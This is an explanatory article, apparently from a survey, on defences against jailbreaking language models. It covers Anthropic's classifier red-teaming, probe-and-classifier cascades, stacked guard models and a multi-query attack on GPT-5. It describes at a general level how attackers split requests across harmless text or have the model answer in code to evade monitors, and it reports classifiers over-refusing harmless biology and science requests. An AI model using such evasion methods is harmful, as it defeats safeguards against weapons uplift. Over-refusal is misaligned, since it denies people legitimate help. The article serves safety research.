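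Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One participant seemed to succeed, but a software error had let users see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier was triggered. Providers therefore have to test the software around a classifier as well as the classifier itself.

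The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Sharma and colleagues trained a second system that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The 3,000-hour figure applies to the prototype, not to this second system.

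The focus on universal jailbreaks also limits what the test can show about single queries. An untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs many correct answers, so it makes sense to defend against methods that supply them all. But the participants extracted some harmful information, and an attacker who needs only one answer may not need a universal method.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

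*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses that further testing exposed in this design. Some attackers scattered a request in pieces through harmless material, which got it past the prompt classifier. Others had the model answer in coded language, which got past the answer classifier. These disguises often made the answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with another. The gap between those two results worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that do less damage.

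They replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then the answer as the model writes it, with the prompt still in its context. Pieces of a request that look harmless separately often become recognisable as harmful when the model combines them in its answer. But the new classifier was a larger model than the old answer classifier, and the system needed 50% more computing power to run.

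To bring the cost down, the researchers had a smaller classifier read everything first and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. If the small one costs a third as much as the large one and passes on 10% of exchanges, the average cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \approx 0.43$$

of the cost of running the large one on everything. The small classifier can afford to be jumpy, because a false alarm at this stage costs some computation but doesn't refuse anyone.

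The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe on the guarded model's activations. For an open model with 27 billion weights, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe passes 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system then combines their scores:

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

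The probe and the classifier work better together than either does alone. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so the probe and the classifier can each catch some attempts that the other misses.

The table compares the four designs. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

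| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious flaws per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is clear. If the original system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, 3.5% of that increase is about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%.

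The evidence on robustness is weaker because serious flaws were so rare. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious flaw, and no attack got all eight questions answered in that much detail. At the original design's rate they would have found about four, so luck could account for much of the difference. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, where testers found eight serious flaws in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. This comparison is still uneven, because the designs guarded different Claude models and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between rounds.

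Most of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% must come from something other than the new architecture, such as better training or a different threshold. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final version refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

These tests also do not set an upper limit on what attackers can do. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the design that has a small and a large classifier, though this took a lot of work and automated tools. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported that an automated attack that relies on many queries has since evaded the classifiers on deployed Claude models.

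### What combining defences gains

Most companies that build on a language model can't put a probe inside it, but they can add ready-made defences around it. Luo and Han tested 15 of these, alone and in combination. Some screen the prompt, some alter it before the model reads it, and some screen the prompt and answer together. They measured each defence by how much it reduced attack success on average:

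$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \frac{\text{ASR}_a - \text{ASR}'_a}{\text{ASR}_a}$$

where $A$ is a set of five attacks, and $\text{ASR}_a$ and $\text{ASR}'_a$ are an attack's success rates without and with the defence. A defence that brings an attack down from 80% to 2% scores 97.5%.

The table shows the best single defence of each kind and the three combinations that Luo and Han recommend. Utility is how often a judge preferred the model's replies to ordinary requests over those of a reference model.

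| Defence | Attack success cut by | Change in utility | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt guard | 79.9% | −9.6% | not given here |
| One prompt modification | 18.1% | −6.7% | not given here |
| One answer guard | 70.8% | −6.8% | not given here |
| Two prompt guards | 86.7% | −9.6% | −0.02 s |
| Two prompt guards, two answer guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s |
| Two prompt guards, one modification, three answer guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s |

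WildGuard was both the best prompt guard and the best answer guard. It did better when it read only the prompt, which is surprising if answers are harder to disguise than prompts. One reason may be that a prompt guard can block an attack because the prompt looks odd, whatever the model would have replied. Several of the attacks also asked for unusual forms of output, which may make the answers harder to judge.

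Altering the prompt achieved little by itself, but it uses no extra memory, and the strongest combination includes it between the two groups of guards.

Adding guards helps less than simple multiplication suggests. The two prompt guards in the fourth row cut attack success by 54.0% and 79.9% when used separately. If they failed independently, the share of attack success left over would be

$$(1 - 0.540) \times (1 - 0.799) \approx 0.09$$

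or about 9%, but the actual figure was 13.3%. For the combination of two prompt guards and two answer guards, the same calculation from the results for each pair predicts 2.9%, and the actual figure was 5.4%. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over different attacks. Still, it fits NIST's warning that safeguards can fail on the same inputs, and a provider that multiplies its guards' miss rates will probably be too optimistic.

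Raising the reduction in attack success from 94.6% to 97.4% also takes guard models with 43 billion weights in total instead of 35 billion, and more than quadruples the delay. This halves the attacks that get through, from 5.4% to 2.6% of the original success rate. That may not be worth two seconds on every reply for a public chatbot, but operators of a service that handles dangerous material might easily accept the delay.

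Luo and Han measured these reductions on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which they chose because attacks succeed on them so often. On the newer GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the strongest combination cut attack success by 100% and 96.3% respectively, and the pair of prompt guards cut it by 90.4% and 84.8%. The attacks could use their full budgets of up to 80 queries per request, so a single disguised prompt would presumably succeed even less often. But Luo and Han picked the five attacks for their success on undefended models. An attacker who knew which guards were in place could look for a disguise that gets past them.

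### What a false refusal rate counts

The two newer models alone rejected none of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The strongest combination wrongly rejected 7.6% of them on one model and 8.0% on the other, while the lighter pair of prompt guards rejected 1.2% on each. Luo and Han inspected the rejections and found that the higher rates came from extreme cases, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card. The strongest combination changed utility on ordinary requests by only +1.4% and −0.5%.

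Luo and Han's percentage is 160 times the 0.05% for Anthropic's classifiers, but the two figures can't be used to compare precision. Luo and Han's is a share of prompts written to cause false alarms, whereas Anthropic's is a share of everything people asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, nearly all of which had nothing to do with weapons. The 0.05% also includes any harmful requests that the classifiers were right to stop.

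A low overall refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for a few people. If 1% of exchanges are about biology and the system refuses only exchanges on that topic, an overall rate of 0.05% means it refuses 5% of them. Cunningham and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in their probe, which flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept blocking work such as virology and toxicology that could help or harm. A cut that large suggests that many of the original blocks had protected nobody, or that Anthropic had decided to accept more risk, but the percentage alone doesn't show which.

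OpenAI has instead tried to make false refusals less annoying. Its cyber security safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this gets in the way of honest users, so it lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Users who were wrongly blocked then get a somewhat worse answer, and any attacker who gets through on the retry is helped only by the weaker model.

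### Near zero and 85%

Published results on leading models seem to contradict each other. In Luo and Han's pilot runs, attacks hardly ever succeeded on the most advanced commercial models, but a study by He and colleagues reports 85% success on GPT-5 within 20 target calls. Both studies used the same 100 requests in their main work, but they differed in many other ways.

| | Luo and Han | He and colleagues |
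|---|---|---|
| Models | Unnamed leading commercial models | GPT-5, version of August 2025 |
| Attacks | Previously published | A new combination of older ideas |
| Calls per request | 5 to 80 in the main tests | Up to 20 |
| Reasoning | Off in the main tests | Highest setting |
| Judge | HarmBench classifier | GPT-4o, counting only its top score |
| Attack success | Near zero, no figures given | 85% |

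The call budgets can't explain the gap, because Luo and Han allowed most of their stronger attacks more calls than He and colleagues did. Reasoning probably can't explain it either, since a model usually resists attacks better when it reasons more.

A lenient judge is also an unlikely explanation. He and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if GPT-4o gave it the highest rating. They also had GPT-4o score the replies with the StrongREJECT rubric, and GPT-5's replies averaged 0.78 out of 1 over all 100 requests, including the failures. The successful replies must therefore have been mostly specific and convincing, at least by GPT-4o's scoring, but nobody checked whether they were correct.

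The new attack accounts for part of the gap. But several attacks that both studies used also did fairly well on GPT-5 with 20 calls or fewer. The code templates succeeded on 33% of requests, rewriting before the query on 31% and branching search on 50%. These rates are far from zero, so the models probably differed too. GPT-5 was about a year old when He and colleagues published, and the models in the pilot runs may have been newer or better guarded. Providers may also have applied stricter filters to Luo and Han's accounts. We can't tell whether these explanations are right without knowing which models the pilot runs used.

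So the near-zero result is evidence only that well-known attacks failed on some leading products at one time. The 85% success rate shows that an attacker with a new method could reliably break a model that had been at the frontier a year earlier. The same attack succeeded on 80% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 46% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6. A simpler version did better on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeding on 57% of requests.

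However, this was a multi-query result. The attack averaged 7.19 calls per request. Each of the 15 failures used all 20 calls, so the successes averaged about five.

The 85% figure is also evidence about safe-completion training, which GPT-5 had. Rewarding a model for safe answers may make it safer with ordinary users, but it didn't stop an attacker who could disguise a request and try again.

### The strongest public systems

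Fewer tests of the newest models have been published, and most of the figures come from the companies that sell them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of cyber security jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure only the model's own refusals, and the product adds further protection through classifiers and account monitoring. OpenAI also says that its safeguards now take better account of context across conversations, which should help when an attacker spreads a request over several of them.

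An outside study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Three judge models voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted most of the attacks, but the study concludes that more weaknesses remain than the overall figures suggest.

People don't always agree on what counts as a weakness. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, but Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A government order then led Anthropic to disable the model. When Fable 5 returned at the start of July, it had a new classifier that blocks the technique behind the order "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable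 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). That figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks new ones.

Anthropic also published a list of the cyber security harms that its classifiers should and shouldn't prevent, and a draft scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. Such a scale could make disputes like the one over the hacker's prompt easier to resolve, because it would distinguish a jailbreak that gets a rude joke out of a model from one that gets a working cyber attack.

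Anthropic considers who is asking as well as the text of the conversation. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic's current top models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber security and biology safeguards. Organisations that need help in those fields can apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme. Because a prompt's wording can't prove who wrote it, this programme gives a biologist at a verified organisation a way to get an answer to a question that looks just like an attacker's.
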